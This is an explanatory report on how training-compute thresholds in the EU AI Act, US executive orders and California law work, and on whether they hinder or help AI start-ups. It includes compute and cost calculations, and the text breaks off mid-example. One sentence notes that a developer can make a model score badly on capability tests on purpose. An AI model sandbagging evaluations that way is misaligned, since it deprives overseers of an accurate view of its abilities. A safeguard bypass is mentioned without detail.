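# Training-compute thresholds in AI regulation and barriers to market entry

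## What a training-compute threshold is and how it could affect entry

A training-compute threshold is a number of arithmetic operations that a law or official order uses to identify the largest AI models. A developer that uses more operations than that to train a model takes on extra duties, such as notifying the authorities, testing the model for dangerous abilities and reporting serious incidents. The European Union's AI Act sets its main threshold at 10^25 operations. A 2023 US executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, set a threshold ten times higher, at 10^26. State laws later used the same figure, beginning with California's.

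Some critics expect training-compute thresholds to protect incumbents, the developers already selling leading models at scale, because a company with billions of dollars in revenue can afford a compliance department that a young rival cannot. Defenders answer that almost every newcomer trains models well below the thresholds and so has no obligations under them. Both effects can occur in different parts of the market. Which is larger depends on how much compute a competitive model needs, what that compute costs, and how compliance costs compare.

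### Counting the operations

Training compute is the total number of operations that computers carry out in training a model. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law-review article, likens it to the distance a car has travelled, as opposed to its speed. The unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, meaning a single step such as an addition or a multiplication. The standard estimate for a language model is

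C = 6ND

where C is training compute, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable values that make up the model) and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. The six comes from a simple count. When a token passes forward through the network, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. The computer then runs a backward pass to work out how each parameter should change, and this costs about twice as much as the forward pass, so four more. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) set out this reasoning, and *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, used the same multiplier. The estimate ignores the operations by which a model relates tokens to one another, which the GPT-3 paper puts at typically less than 10% of the total.

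Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 operations, a little under two-thirds of the EU threshold of 10^25. Meta's largest Llama 3 model had 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion training tokens, which gives about 3.8 × 10^25, the figure *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports. That is nearly four times the EU threshold but well short of 10^26. With 15 trillion tokens, a model crosses 10^25 at about 111 billion parameters and 10^26 at about 1.1 trillion. Small models fall far below both thresholds. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, applied the same formula to a group of models with between 1 and 8 billion parameters and got totals from 1.8 × 10^22 to 1.7 × 10^24.

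Compute is harder to count for the many recent models that use a "mixture-of-experts" design, which divides a model's parameters into groups and activates only some of them for each token. *UberWeb* follows the usual practice of letting N stand for the active parameters alone. For a hypothetical model with a trillion parameters, 30 billion of them active for any one token, trained on 15 trillion tokens, this gives 2.7 × 10^24 operations, well below both thresholds, whereas counting all the parameters gives 9 × 10^25, nine times the EU threshold.

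There is also no agreed rule on which stages of training to count. Estimates typically cover only the final run of pre-training, the long first stage on general text. The AI Act's recitals also include fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, recommend counting only pre-training, partly because fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much compute. Their figure predates the heavy use of compute for reinforcement learning in reasoning models, so the choice probably matters more now. It matters most to a newcomer that starts from another company's open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download). Such a firm carries out only the later stages of training, so whether it approaches a threshold depends on whether those stages count.

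### What the lines cost in money

Meta reported about 400 trillion useful operations a second from each of 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips, roughly 41% of the chips' theoretical peak. At that rate, 10^25 operations take 2.5 × 10^10 chip-seconds, or about 7 million chip-hours, which cost $14 million at $2 per chip-hour. Performing 10^26 operations takes 70 million chip-hours and costs $140 million. A cluster the size of Meta's would pass the EU's 10^25 threshold in about 18 days and the 10^26 threshold in just under six months.

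Other estimates from 2024 were lower. In *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI developer Anthropic, estimated $6.9 million for 10^25 operations and $69 million for 10^26. Clark also assumed $2 an hour, but with training in 8-bit numbers, which an H100 processes twice as fast as the 16-bit numbers Meta used. Clark then multiplied by 1.5 to allow for bugs and failed runs, which gave $10.4 million and $104 million. Heim and Koessler give $7 million and $70 million. The gap between $7 million and $14 million therefore comes mostly from the number format, and either figure is adequate for judging whether compliance costs are large or small relative to training costs.

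Rental prices have risen since then. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reported that H100s rented for $2.74 an hour in actual transactions in mid-October 2026, while the median advertised rate was $3.53, based on only 36 listings. At those prices and 400 trillion operations a second per chip, a training run of 10^25 operations would cost $19 million to $25 million, and one of 10^26 would cost $190 million to $245 million. Newer chips do more work in an hour but cost more to rent. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put Nvidia's B200 at $9.52 an hour in late November. All these estimates cover only the chips for one final training run, not staff, data or earlier experiments.

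The table lists the main lines, with the cost of that much compute at $2 per H100-hour.

| Jurisdiction and rule | Line (operations) | Compute cost | Effect of crossing | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, guidelines under the AI Act | 10^23 | $140,000 | Model generally counts as general-purpose if it generates language, images or video | In force |
| EU, AI Act | 10^25 | $14 million | Presumption of systemic risk, with stricter duties | In force |
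| US, Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 (10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences) | $140 million ($140,000) | Reports to the federal government | Revoked January 2025 |
| California, SB 1047 | 10^26, plus a training-cost test | $140 million | Safety duties | Vetoed 2024 |
| California, SB 53 | 10^26 | $140 million | Duties for frontier developers, heavier above $500 million in revenue | In force |

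The lowest threshold, 10^23 operations, covers models that few people would call frontier systems. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes that amount of compute as typical of a one-billion-parameter model trained on a large dataset, and the threshold only serves to classify models as general-purpose. The dispute over incumbents and newcomers concerns the two higher thresholds.

### Why lawmakers chose compute

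Heim and Koessler, then both at the Centre for the Governance of AI, make the fullest case for using training compute as the measure. A developer can calculate it cheaply from the model's design or from records of chip use. The developer can also estimate it before training starts, and has good reason to when the run will cost millions. This lets a regulator impose duties that apply during development. The company that rents out the chips can check the total without seeing the model's design or data. Tests of what a model can do are closer to what regulators worry about, but nobody can run them until a model exists, experts disagree about how to do them, and a developer can make a model score badly on purpose.

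Training compute is only indirectly linked to risk. More compute tends to lower a model's prediction error, lower error tends to bring greater abilities, and greater abilities tend to bring greater risk. None of these correlations is perfect, and Heim and Koessler call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk. They would therefore use a compute threshold only as a first filter. Crossing it should trigger notification and closer study, which should then determine the safeguards the developer needs. They compare this approach with the EU's Digital Services Act, under which online platforms with 45 million monthly users must assess the risks they create.

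One argument for compute thresholds is that training with more compute costs more, so a high enough threshold applies to well-funded organisations but not to start-ups and academics. If chips become cheaper per operation, however, smaller developers will cross a fixed threshold. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projected that 165 models would exceed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028 and 81 would exceed 10^26. Better algorithms also let developers reach a given capability with less compute. That is a reason to lower the threshold, but it also puts the capability within reach of less wealthy developers, which is a reason to raise it.

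### The objection that compute tracks risk poorly

The best-known critique is the essay *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) by Sara Hooker, then head of the research lab at Cohere, a Canadian developer of language models. Hooker calls the relationship between compute and risk "highly uncertain and rapidly changing" and finds no published justification for either 10^25 or 10^26. She points out that some small models outperform much larger ones, as Llama 3 8B does Falcon 180B. On one public leaderboard, the best daily score among models of 13 billion parameters or fewer rose from about 39% to 77% in two years.

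That evidence is weaker than it looks because it mostly compares parameter counts, while training compute depends on both parameters and the amount of training data. A small model trained on a lot of data can therefore use a lot of compute. *UberWeb* puts Qwen3-4B at 8.6 × 10^23 operations and a Llama model with twice as many parameters at 7.2 × 10^23. The comparisons also tend to be between a newer small model and an older large one, so they show that methods improved in between but are weaker evidence about two models trained in the same year.

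Hooker's argument about what training compute leaves out is stronger. The measure excludes compute spent when a model answers a question, such as by reasoning at length or generating many answers and keeping the best. Hooker estimates that these techniques can bring gains of 5 to 20 times base performance. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) makes the same point and adds distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's outputs and gets similar abilities for much less compute. Hooker also recommends counting every expert in a mixture-of-experts model, and notes that a model serving many languages needs extra compute for each one, so a single threshold may penalise developers who try to reach more of the world.

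Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) turns the essay into advice for policymakers, so the two are better read as one argument than as independent findings. It also predicts that developers may limit training compute to stay under a threshold and use other methods to raise performance. Heim and Koessler doubt that developers could do this without giving up much capability, because with a given set of algorithms, less compute means a less capable model. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* offers a related defence of thresholds, arguing that the leading language models have consistently been those with the most training compute, even if some small models beat some large ones.

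For safety, the main question is how many dangerous models the threshold would miss, but its effect on entry depends on whether a newcomer can compete while staying below it. The more right Hooker is, the better a newcomer can do this, free of the duties its larger rivals carry. If Transformer is right, a newcomer has to cross the threshold to match the leaders.

Hooker's proposed remedy is a moving threshold that would cover the top 5 to 10% of models each year on an index of several measures. A start-up would find this harder to plan around than a fixed number, which is cruder but known in advance. A developer could not be sure before training whether its model would be covered, because that would depend on test results and on what other developers released.

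### Two definitions of a barrier to entry

Economists have never agreed on one definition of a barrier to entry. Joe Bain, in *Barriers to New Competition* (1956), defined it as an advantage that lets established sellers keep prices above the competitive level for a long time without drawing in new firms. George Stigler, in *The Organization of Industry* (1968), defined it as a cost that a firm must bear to enter an industry but that firms already there do not bear.

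Suppose every developer of a model trained with more than 10^25 operations must spend $5 million a year on compliance. Stigler would see no barrier to entry, because incumbents and entrants pay the same amount. Bain might well see one, because the expense raises the sales a firm needs to break even and lets incumbents charge somewhat more before a new rival finds it worthwhile to enter. Bain counted economies of scale among the main sources of barriers, while Stigler's definition excludes them as long as the entrant has access to the same technology. Both would see a barrier if the rule exempted models already on sale, because only later entrants would pay.

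Stigler's definition of a barrier to entry is poorly suited to judging thresholds because it rules out almost every uniform duty in advance, even one that halved the number of competitors. Bain's definition is closer to what critics of thresholds have in mind, but applying it requires evidence about prices and entry that nobody can collect quickly in a market this young. Stigler's question of who pays is still useful when a threshold exempts smaller models, since the incumbent then bears a cost that the newcomer avoids.

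### How a line could hinder or help newcomers

The burden argument is that compliance weighs more heavily on smaller firms because much of its cost is fixed. Writing a safety framework or hiring people to run evaluations costs about the same whether a company has a thousand customers or a hundred million. If the work costs $1 million a year (a figure chosen only for illustration), it takes 5% of revenue at a firm with $20 million in sales and 0.01% at a firm with $10 billion. The burden also depends on where the threshold is set. The same $1 million adds about 7% to the $14 million cost of a training run at 10^25, which could be enough to affect a developer's decision, but only about 0.7% to the cost of a run at 10^26.

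There is also the effect of the jump itself, since the duties arrive all at once. Let V(C) be what a developer expects to earn from a model with C operations of training compute, p the price of one operation, T the threshold and F the cost of the duties. A developer whose ideal model would use C* operations, somewhere above T, will cross only if

[V(C*) − pC*] − [V(T) − pT] > F

The left-hand side is the profit the developer gives up by stopping at the threshold. When C* is barely above T, this profit is close to zero and the developer does better to stop. When C* is ten times T, it is probably large, and F has little effect on the decision. A sharp threshold should therefore produce a cluster of models just below it and a gap just above. The pressure to stop falls on developers whose plans exceed the threshold by a modest amount, and these are more likely to be growing newcomers than incumbents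 already far past it.

A threshold can also make entry easier, because a newcomer below it avoids regulatory costs that its larger rivals bear. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* lists this exemption among the main attractions of the approach. The exemption's value depends on how capable a model can be while staying below the threshold. The article cites research finding that better algorithms contribute the equivalent of a doubling of compute every nine months. At that pace, a developer that stayed at 10^25 FLOP for three years would gain the equivalent of a sixteenfold increase in compute. But the article also reports that the compute used to train leading models grew four to five times a year up to May 2024, a rate that amounts to at least 64-fold growth over three years, and the leaders benefit from better algorithms too. If both trends held, models exempt under a fixed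 threshold would keep improving but fall further behind the best. The exemption would then help a newcomer selling a cheap model for ordinary office work, but do little for one trying to overtake the incumbents at the frontier.

Lawmakers can soften the jump in duties at a compute threshold by adding a size test, such as a minimum revenue or training cost. Under California's SB 53, a small company whose model passes 10^26 operations avoids the heaviest duties until its revenue grows past a set level, so the jump still comes, but later.

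### Five tests

Five kinds of evidence can show which of these effects is the stronger under a given rule.

1. Who the rule covers. If only long-established developers are above the line, newcomers are getting an exemption. If young firms are above it too, the burden argument at least has someone to apply to. Coverage is often a matter of estimate, since many developers do not publish their training compute. As of July 2024, Heim and Koessler could find only one model available in the EU with an officially reported figure above 10^25, and it came from a start-up, Inflection.

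2. Compliance cost as a share of training cost. A bill of 1% is unlikely to change anyone's plans, while one of 30% could. The ratio leaves out delay, which may hurt a firm with a few months of cash more than any fee.

3. Developers stopping just below a line. A cluster at, say, 9 × 10^24 would be the clearest sign that the jump discourages growth. A single model in that region shows very little. Llama 3 70B, with about 15 trillion tokens, comes out at 6.3 × 10^24, yet Meta trained a model of 3.8 × 10^25 in the same family, so fear of the line can hardly explain the smaller one.

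4. Models withheld from a market. A developer may sell a model elsewhere and keep it out of the jurisdiction with the threshold. If the developer is a newcomer, that supports the burden argument. If it is an incumbent, its absence leaves room for others. In either case the reason matters, because privacy or copyright law can keep a model out of a market just as well as a compute line can.

5. Newcomers crossing anyway. A young company that trains past the line, meets the duties and goes on competing is direct evidence that the rule did not shut it out. Such cases leave no trace of the companies that looked at the duties and never tried.

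## The 2023 US executive order and its 10^26 reporting line

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023. Section 4.2 gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from companies developing, or showing an intent to develop, "dual-use foundation models". The order defined these as models that are broadly trained, have at least tens of billions of parameters, and perform well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that seriously threaten security, such as helping non-experts make biological weapons. Until Commerce set its own technical conditions, the order applied the reporting requirement to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations.

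The legal basis was the Defense Production Act, which the Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, describes as a Cold War-era law that gives the president powers to ensure national defence. The part that Commerce relied on lets the president demand information, require reports and inspect records, including for studies of whether US industry can supply the military. A developer that crossed the 10^26 threshold had to tell the government what it was doing, but it did not need permission to train or release the model, and section 4.2 did not require it to wait for a response.

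Developers had to report three kinds of information:

- their current and planned training, and how they protected it against sophisticated attackers
- who owned and held the model's weights (its trained parameters), and how they secured them
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model misbehave or reveal dangerous abilities, and what the company had done in response

Until the government published testing guidance, the third item covered the results of any tests the company "has conducted" on subjects such as biological weapons, software vulnerabilities and self-replication. On a plain reading, a company had to hand over existing results but did not have to commission new tests, which kept compliance costs low for a newcomer without an evaluation team.

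### The lines for biology and for computing clusters

For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as protein or gene sequences, the line was 10^23 operations, a thousand times lower. That much compute costs about $140,000, which a start-up or a university laboratory can afford. The start-up EvolutionaryScale reported using about 10^24 operations for its 2024 protein model ESM3, ten times the biology line. This part of the order was therefore much more likely to apply to small organisations than the general line was.

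The order also required anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster to report its location and total computing power. A cluster counted if it was in a single data centre, had network links faster than 100 gigabits a second and could in theory perform 10^20 operations a second. An Nvidia H100 peaks at roughly 10^15 operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic, so about 100,000 of them would reach this computing threshold, or half as many if one counts the faster 8-bit arithmetic. Renting 100,000 H100s at $2 an hour each costs about $1.75 billion a year. The 16,384 chips that Meta used for Llama 3 had a sixth of the threshold capacity. At the efficiency Meta achieved, a cluster at the threshold would complete 10^26 operations in 28 days.

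A newcomer that rented its chips would probably have left reporting the cluster to the cloud company that owned it. A foreign newcomer had a different concern, because section 4.2 also told Commerce to propose rules requiring US cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models on their machines. Harned, in *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, pointed out that developers were learning to spread training across several sites, and that several smaller clusters might never trigger the cluster test.

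### How many models were above 10^26

Probably no model had reached the reporting line of 10^26 operations when Biden signed the order. Outside estimates put OpenAI's GPT-4, the leading model at the time, at about 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the line. Annotating the order that week, Paul Scharre of the think tank CNAS (2023) put the cost of training a foundation model at tens of millions of dollars, while 10^26 operations would have cost roughly $70 million to $140 million in chips alone. In September 2024, the Commerce Department still judged that the line exceeded "all or virtually all models in use".

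President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025. By then, no company had announced the release of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations. Grok 3, the first model that outside estimates place clearly above that threshold, came out the following month, but its developer, xAI, had probably done most of the training while the order was in force. xAI was a newcomer, less than two years old, but it had raised billions of dollars, and a quarterly report would not have held it back.

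The order provides almost no evidence on whether developers stop just short of a threshold, because few models trained in 2023 and 2024 used anywhere near 10^26 operations.

### The proposed rule of September 2024

In September 2024, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, proposed a permanent reporting system. The bureau's *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024) described it as mandatory for the world's leading AI developers and cloud providers. The full text in the Federal Register (2024) explains how the system would have worked.

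Each quarter, a company would email the bureau if it had carried out a training run of more than 10^26 operations or planned one within six months. Large clusters would trigger the same notice. The bureau suggested raising the network-speed threshold to 300 gigabits a second and dropped the requirement that the machines share one building, which would have narrowed the gap Harned described. After receiving a notice, the bureau would send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer, 14 days to fix an incomplete filing and seven days to clarify an answer. A company that no longer had anything to report would have to confirm this for seven quarters before it could stop notifying the bureau.

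The proposal also counted later stages of training, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback. The reporting duty applied to a "training run" that the company itself conducted, so a newcomer adapting someone else's open-weight model would apparently have counted only the compute it used itself. A separate survey would cover biological models.

The bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the lines for models or clusters, all of them "well-resourced technology companies". It put the total burden at 5,000 hours a year, which for 15 companies is about 333 hours each, or two months of one person's work. At an assumed $200 an hour, each company would spend $67,000 a year, about 0.05% of the $140 million in compute needed for a single run at the line. If one company had to do all 5,000 hours, it would spend $1 million, or 0.7%. The bureau had an interest in a low figure,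 but even an estimate ten times higher would not change a developer's plans.

The bureau's reasoning about small firms was less careful. Federal law requires an agency to analyse a rule's effect on small entities unless it certifies that the effect will not be significant. The bureau certified this, reasoning that anyone able to cross the thresholds must have large resources. But the official definition of a small business in this sector is based on annual revenue (up to $47 million) and number of employees (up to 1,500). An AI start-up can raise a billion dollars from investors before it sells anything, so it could count as small and still train a model with more than 10^26 operations. The filing cost would also be trivial for such a firm, so the mistake probably mattered little in practice.

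Omaar (2024), in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, objected to the use of computing thresholds on behalf of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank. Hooker had made the same complaint about the measure earlier that year, and it could be right even if reporting cost nothing. An argument that the rule harmed competition would need other grounds, since reporting would take so few hours. The best are that the bureau could ask about matters beyond its published list of topics, and that a company had to disclose its plans six months ahead. A leak of those plans would hurt a newcomer with one promising project more than an incumbent with ten. The bureau acknowledged that the information it collected was "extremely sensitive" and asked for advice on how to store it.

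### What companies actually filed

The bureau sent a mandatory survey on January 26, 2024, two days before the order's deadline, to companies it had identified as developing or planning dual-use foundation models. The Federal Register notice refers to companies that completed the survey, so the government received some reports. The bureau did not publish who answered, how many did, or what they wrote, and eight months later the range it gave the public still started at zero. The Defense Production Act forbids disclosing such filings unless the president decides that withholding them would harm the national defence.

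Commerce had not issued a final rule when Trump revoked the order, so the quarterly reports never began. Nobody outside the government can say whether any newcomer filed, whether the forms took the expected number of hours, or whether officials used the answers. Because the system ran for only one survey, the order provides little evidence that compute reporting is either harmless or burdensome.

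### The diffusion rule and its control on model weights

In its last week, in January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI diffusion rule, which mainly controlled exports of advanced chips. The rule also went much further than the reporting requirement by restricting exports of the weights of models trained with the same 10^26 operations or more. It sorted countries into three tiers. According to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, companies could not export these weights to the lowest tier, and elsewhere only companies headquartered in the top tier could store them, in data centres that met strict security standards. Open-weight models were exempt.

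Unlike the reporting order, this rule could have kept a competitor out of a market. A developer based outside the top tier could not have hosted a covered American model on its own machines. A US newcomer with a closed model would have needed highly secure data centres to serve customers abroad, and the large cloud companies were best placed to provide them. A newcomer that released its weights openly would have avoided these restrictions. None of these effects had time to appear, because Commerce announced in May 2025, just before companies had to comply, that it would withdraw the rule and not enforce it. Chris McGuire, speaking on ChinaTalk in June 2026, confirmed that the Trump administration was not enforcing the controls on model weights.

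### Control without a published number

The next federal policy on frontier models had no compute threshold. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order Trump signed on June 2, told agencies to build a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency decides what level of ability makes a model a "covered frontier model". Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance.

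Ten days later the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter that barred all foreign nationals, including the company's own employees, from using its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic switched both models off for every customer, and access returned on July 1. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic wrote that the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company understood the concern to be a way around Fable's safeguards, and said that other public models could find the same software flaws without bypassing safeguards. McGuire described the document as an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that places an export control on the company receiving it. Other companies did not have to comply with the letter and could not read it to learn what to avoid.

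On June 26 OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. According to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), OpenAI said this kind of access process should not become the "long-term default". The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) concluded the same day that the voluntary programme had become a preapproval system in practice. In August, the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) reached the same view from the other side of politics and called Biden's order small by comparison.

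This system may burden a newcomer well behind the leaders less than a compute threshold would. Both known interventions affected incumbents, and customers had a reason to try other companies' models while the incumbents' best ones were off the market. A company could also train a model with more than 10^26 operations without having to report it to the federal government, provided the model was unremarkable at hacking. Open-weight developers may be exempt, since *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) describes the framework as covering certain models whose developers do not release their code.

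It is considerably harder for a newcomer that wants to overtake the incumbents. A developer can calculate its training compute in advance, but not its score on a classified test. The order does let developers ask the government whether a model still in development is likely to be covered, which most helps those who already know whom to ask. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), a Lawfare analysis published in October, reported that the administration had still not released the framework it finalised in August, and that it was unclear which models the framework covered and who had access to it. A start-up that has not seen the framework cannot budget for its requirements. Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article, so the two sources present one person's case, but the secrecy is not in dispute.

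Delay is also far more expensive than paperwork. A company renting 16,384 H100s at $2 an hour each pays about $790,000 a day, or nearly $24 million over a 30-day review, although it can use the chips for other work while it waits. A suspension after launch is worse. According to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5*, Anthropic could keep selling its other models, including Claude Opus 4.8. A newcomer with a single product would have had no revenue for 19 days and would not have known when sales could resume.

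A published threshold also applies to every developer that crosses it. Lawfare reported in June that the government had no plans to put similar controls on other models with comparable cyber abilities. If officials can treat similar models differently, good relations with them become a competitive advantage. Incumbents have had more time to build those relations, although Anthropic's experience shows that size does not guarantee them. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) reported that some in the industry longed for Biden-style regulation. It quoted Saif Khan, a former Biden adviser, who called the new approach an "opaque, almost vibes-based system".

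Protect Democracy, the advocacy group Allen writes for, sued on September 1 to obtain the framework, its legal basis and the names of the participating companies. Without those names, outsiders cannot tell whether any newcomer has gone through a review.

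## The EU AI Act's 10^25 presumption of systemic risk

The European Union kept its published compute threshold while the US government was replacing its own with secret criteria. The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, presumes that a general-purpose AI model (one able to perform many different tasks) poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Providers of such models have had extra duties since August 2, 2025. The European Commission, the EU's executive, gained the power to fine them a year later, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Reaching the EU threshold costs about $14 million in compute, so a well-funded start-up can cross it much earlier in its growth than the US one.

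### The 2023 negotiations

The Commission's 2021 proposal had no chapter on general-purpose models. After the release of ChatGPT, the European Parliament voted in June 2023 for duties on every "foundation model", whatever its size. That autumn the Spanish government, then chairing the talks among member states, suggested tiers that reserved the heavier duties for the most capable models.

In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for the models themselves. In a joint paper they argued that the law should regulate uses of AI and that model developers should follow codes of conduct, with no penalties at first. France had a seven-month-old start-up, Mistral, that hoped to compete with OpenAI, and Germany had Aleph Alpha. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, argued publicly that the Act should regulate products rather than the underlying models. Cédric O, a former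 French digital minister who advised Mistral and held shares in it, warned that the Act could kill the company. This was a strong form of the burden argument, but Mistral's advocates made it before negotiators had settled the duties or the compute threshold.

The December 2023 deal kept binding duties and divided them into two tiers. Every general-purpose provider had to complete some paperwork, and only those whose models were trained with more than 10^25 operations had to assess and reduce systemic risks. The three governments' idea of codes remained in the form of the Code of Practice, which providers can voluntarily follow to show that they comply with the binding duties.

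The negotiators did not publish a calculation behind the number. They most likely chose it because it was low enough to include GPT-4, which a threshold of 10^26 would have missed. In questions and answers published that month, the Commission said the models above the threshold were GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini. President Macron complained days later that Europe risked regulating things it would no longer invent, but France voted for the final text in February 2024.

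### Classification, notification and the right to object

Article 51 ties systemic risk to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Training compute is only evidence of these capabilities, but the law presumes that a model has them if its training used more than 10^25 operations.

Article 52 gives the provider two weeks to notify the European Commission once the model crosses the threshold, or once the provider knows that it will. The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) start this period earlier. A provider should estimate its total compute before the main training run begins and, if the estimate is above the threshold, notify the Commission within two weeks. The notice must give the compute to two significant figures and explain how the provider estimated it, which takes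 a few days' work at most.

The provider may argue in the same notice that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. Its best argument is that the model is not among the most advanced. The Commission compares the model with the most advanced models at the time of notification and considers how far its compute exceeds the threshold, so providers behind the leaders should find this argument easier to make as the leaders advance. A start-up that trains a model with 1.5 × 10^25 operations in 2026 uses less compute than OpenAI probably used for GPT-4 three years earlier. A provider cannot argue that its safeguards have removed the risk, because the Commission treats safeguards as part of the provider's duties.

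This right to object is less useful to a newcomer than it looks. The provider bears the burden of proof, and the amended text on the European Commission's *Article 52* page contains no deadline for a decision. The duties apply until the Commission informs the provider that it has accepted the argument, and by then a start-up may already have paid for most of the compliance work. *EU AI Act*, a client note by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, argues that rising compliance costs hinder the competitiveness of providers whose models are above the threshold but much smaller than the leaders'. The note gives no figures, but a slow objection procedure would matter most to these providers.

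Staying below 10^25 does not guarantee exemption either. The Commission can designate a smaller model as a systemic-risk model, on its own initiative or after an alert from its panel of scientific experts. Annex XIII of the Act lists what it must consider:

- the number of parameters, the training data and the training compute
- the kinds of input and output the model handles
- its benchmark results, autonomy and access to tools
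- its reach in the EU market and its number of registered users

The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. This is only one of the criteria for designation, but a newcomer with a cheap and popular model could meet it through commercial success alone. A designated provider must wait six months before asking for a reassessment, and must give new reasons.

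### What each tier requires

Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the Act's full text as amended this year. The table lists the main duties in Articles 52 to 55.

| Duty | Below the line, closed model | Below the line, free and open-source | Systemic-risk model, any licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for regulators | Yes | No | Yes |
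| Give information to companies building on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Have a policy for complying with EU copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Appoint an EU representative, if based outside the EU | Yes | No | Yes |
| Notify the Commission | No | No | Yes |
| Evaluate the model, including adversarial testing | No | No | Yes |
| Assess and reduce systemic risks | No | No | Yes |
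| Track and report serious incidents | No | No | Yes |
| Secure the model and its physical infrastructure | No | No | Yes |

A newcomer below 10^25 FLOP is therefore only partly exempt. Its remaining duties mostly involve writing documents from its own records, although a copyright policy may also limit what data it can use. The duties added above the threshold require specialist staff and continue for as long as the model is in use. Evaluation and security are also largely fixed costs.

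One of the general duties also helps newcomers that build applications on another company's model, by giving these start-ups a right to information about what the model can and cannot do. They can also complain to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises model providers, if they believe the provider has broken the rules.

### What the guidelines count

The Commission published its guidelines in July 2025, two weeks before the duties began to apply. The guidelines do not bind providers or courts, but they set out how the Commission will enforce the Act.

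The Commission's indicative test for a general-purpose model is more than 10^23 operations of training compute together with the ability to generate text, speech, images from text or video from text. To choose the number, the Commission looked at eight models with between 600 million and 3.8 billion parameters, trained with 7.5 × 10^22 to 6.5 × 10^23 operations. It had consulted on a lower figure, but raised it after deciding that the research models of universities and non-profits were poor examples of what the Act should cover. A model that can do only a narrow job, such as transcribing speech or playing chess, is outside the rules even if its training used 10^24 operations. Reaching the 10^23 threshold costs about $140,000 in compute, so the test still covers almost any company that trains a commercial language model from scratch.

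Developers must generally count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities toward the 10^25 threshold, including compute used for fine-tuning and for generating private synthetic data, even data they discard. If a developer generates 100 answers and trains on the best 10, it must count the compute used to generate all 100. The rule probably covers much of the reinforcement learning behind reasoning models, in which a model generates many attempts at a problem and learns from the results.

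Providers can leave out:

- evaluations and red-teaming
- failed experiments, and research that only teaches the staff something
- synthetic data that is publicly accessible
- the training of a larger "parent" model from which they distil a smaller one

The last exclusion helps newcomers. Suppose a start-up uses an open-weight model with 400 billion parameters to generate one trillion tokens of training text. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, so the start-up adds 2 × (400 × 10^9) × 10^12 = 8 × 10^23 operations to its total, or 8% of the threshold. It does not count the much larger amount of compute that the original developer used to train the model. Distillation therefore lets a newcomer get closer to the leaders' performance while remaining in the lower tier.

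The Commission's method also favours mixture-of-experts models. It multiplies the number of training passes by the operations in each pass, and parameters that are inactive for a token add almost no operations. Even a trillion-parameter model can therefore stay well below the 10^25 threshold if only a small share of its parameters is active for each token.

Providers may estimate training compute by any method they believe is accurate to within 30%. Every operation counts equally, whatever its numerical precision, so a developer that trains in 8-bit arithmetic reaches the threshold for roughly half the money of one that trains in 16-bit.

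### A start-up that modifies another company's model

Many newcomers download an open-weight model and train it further instead of training one from scratch. The Act does not specify when this makes them providers. Under the Commission's one-third rule, a company that modifies a model becomes the provider of the modified version if it uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. The Commission chose a relative test because the same amount of new training data takes more compute on a larger model.

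Take a start-up that fine-tunes Meta's largest Llama 3 model, with its 405 billion parameters, on 50 billion tokens of legal documents. The work takes

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (50 × 10^9) ≈ 1.2 × 10^23 operations

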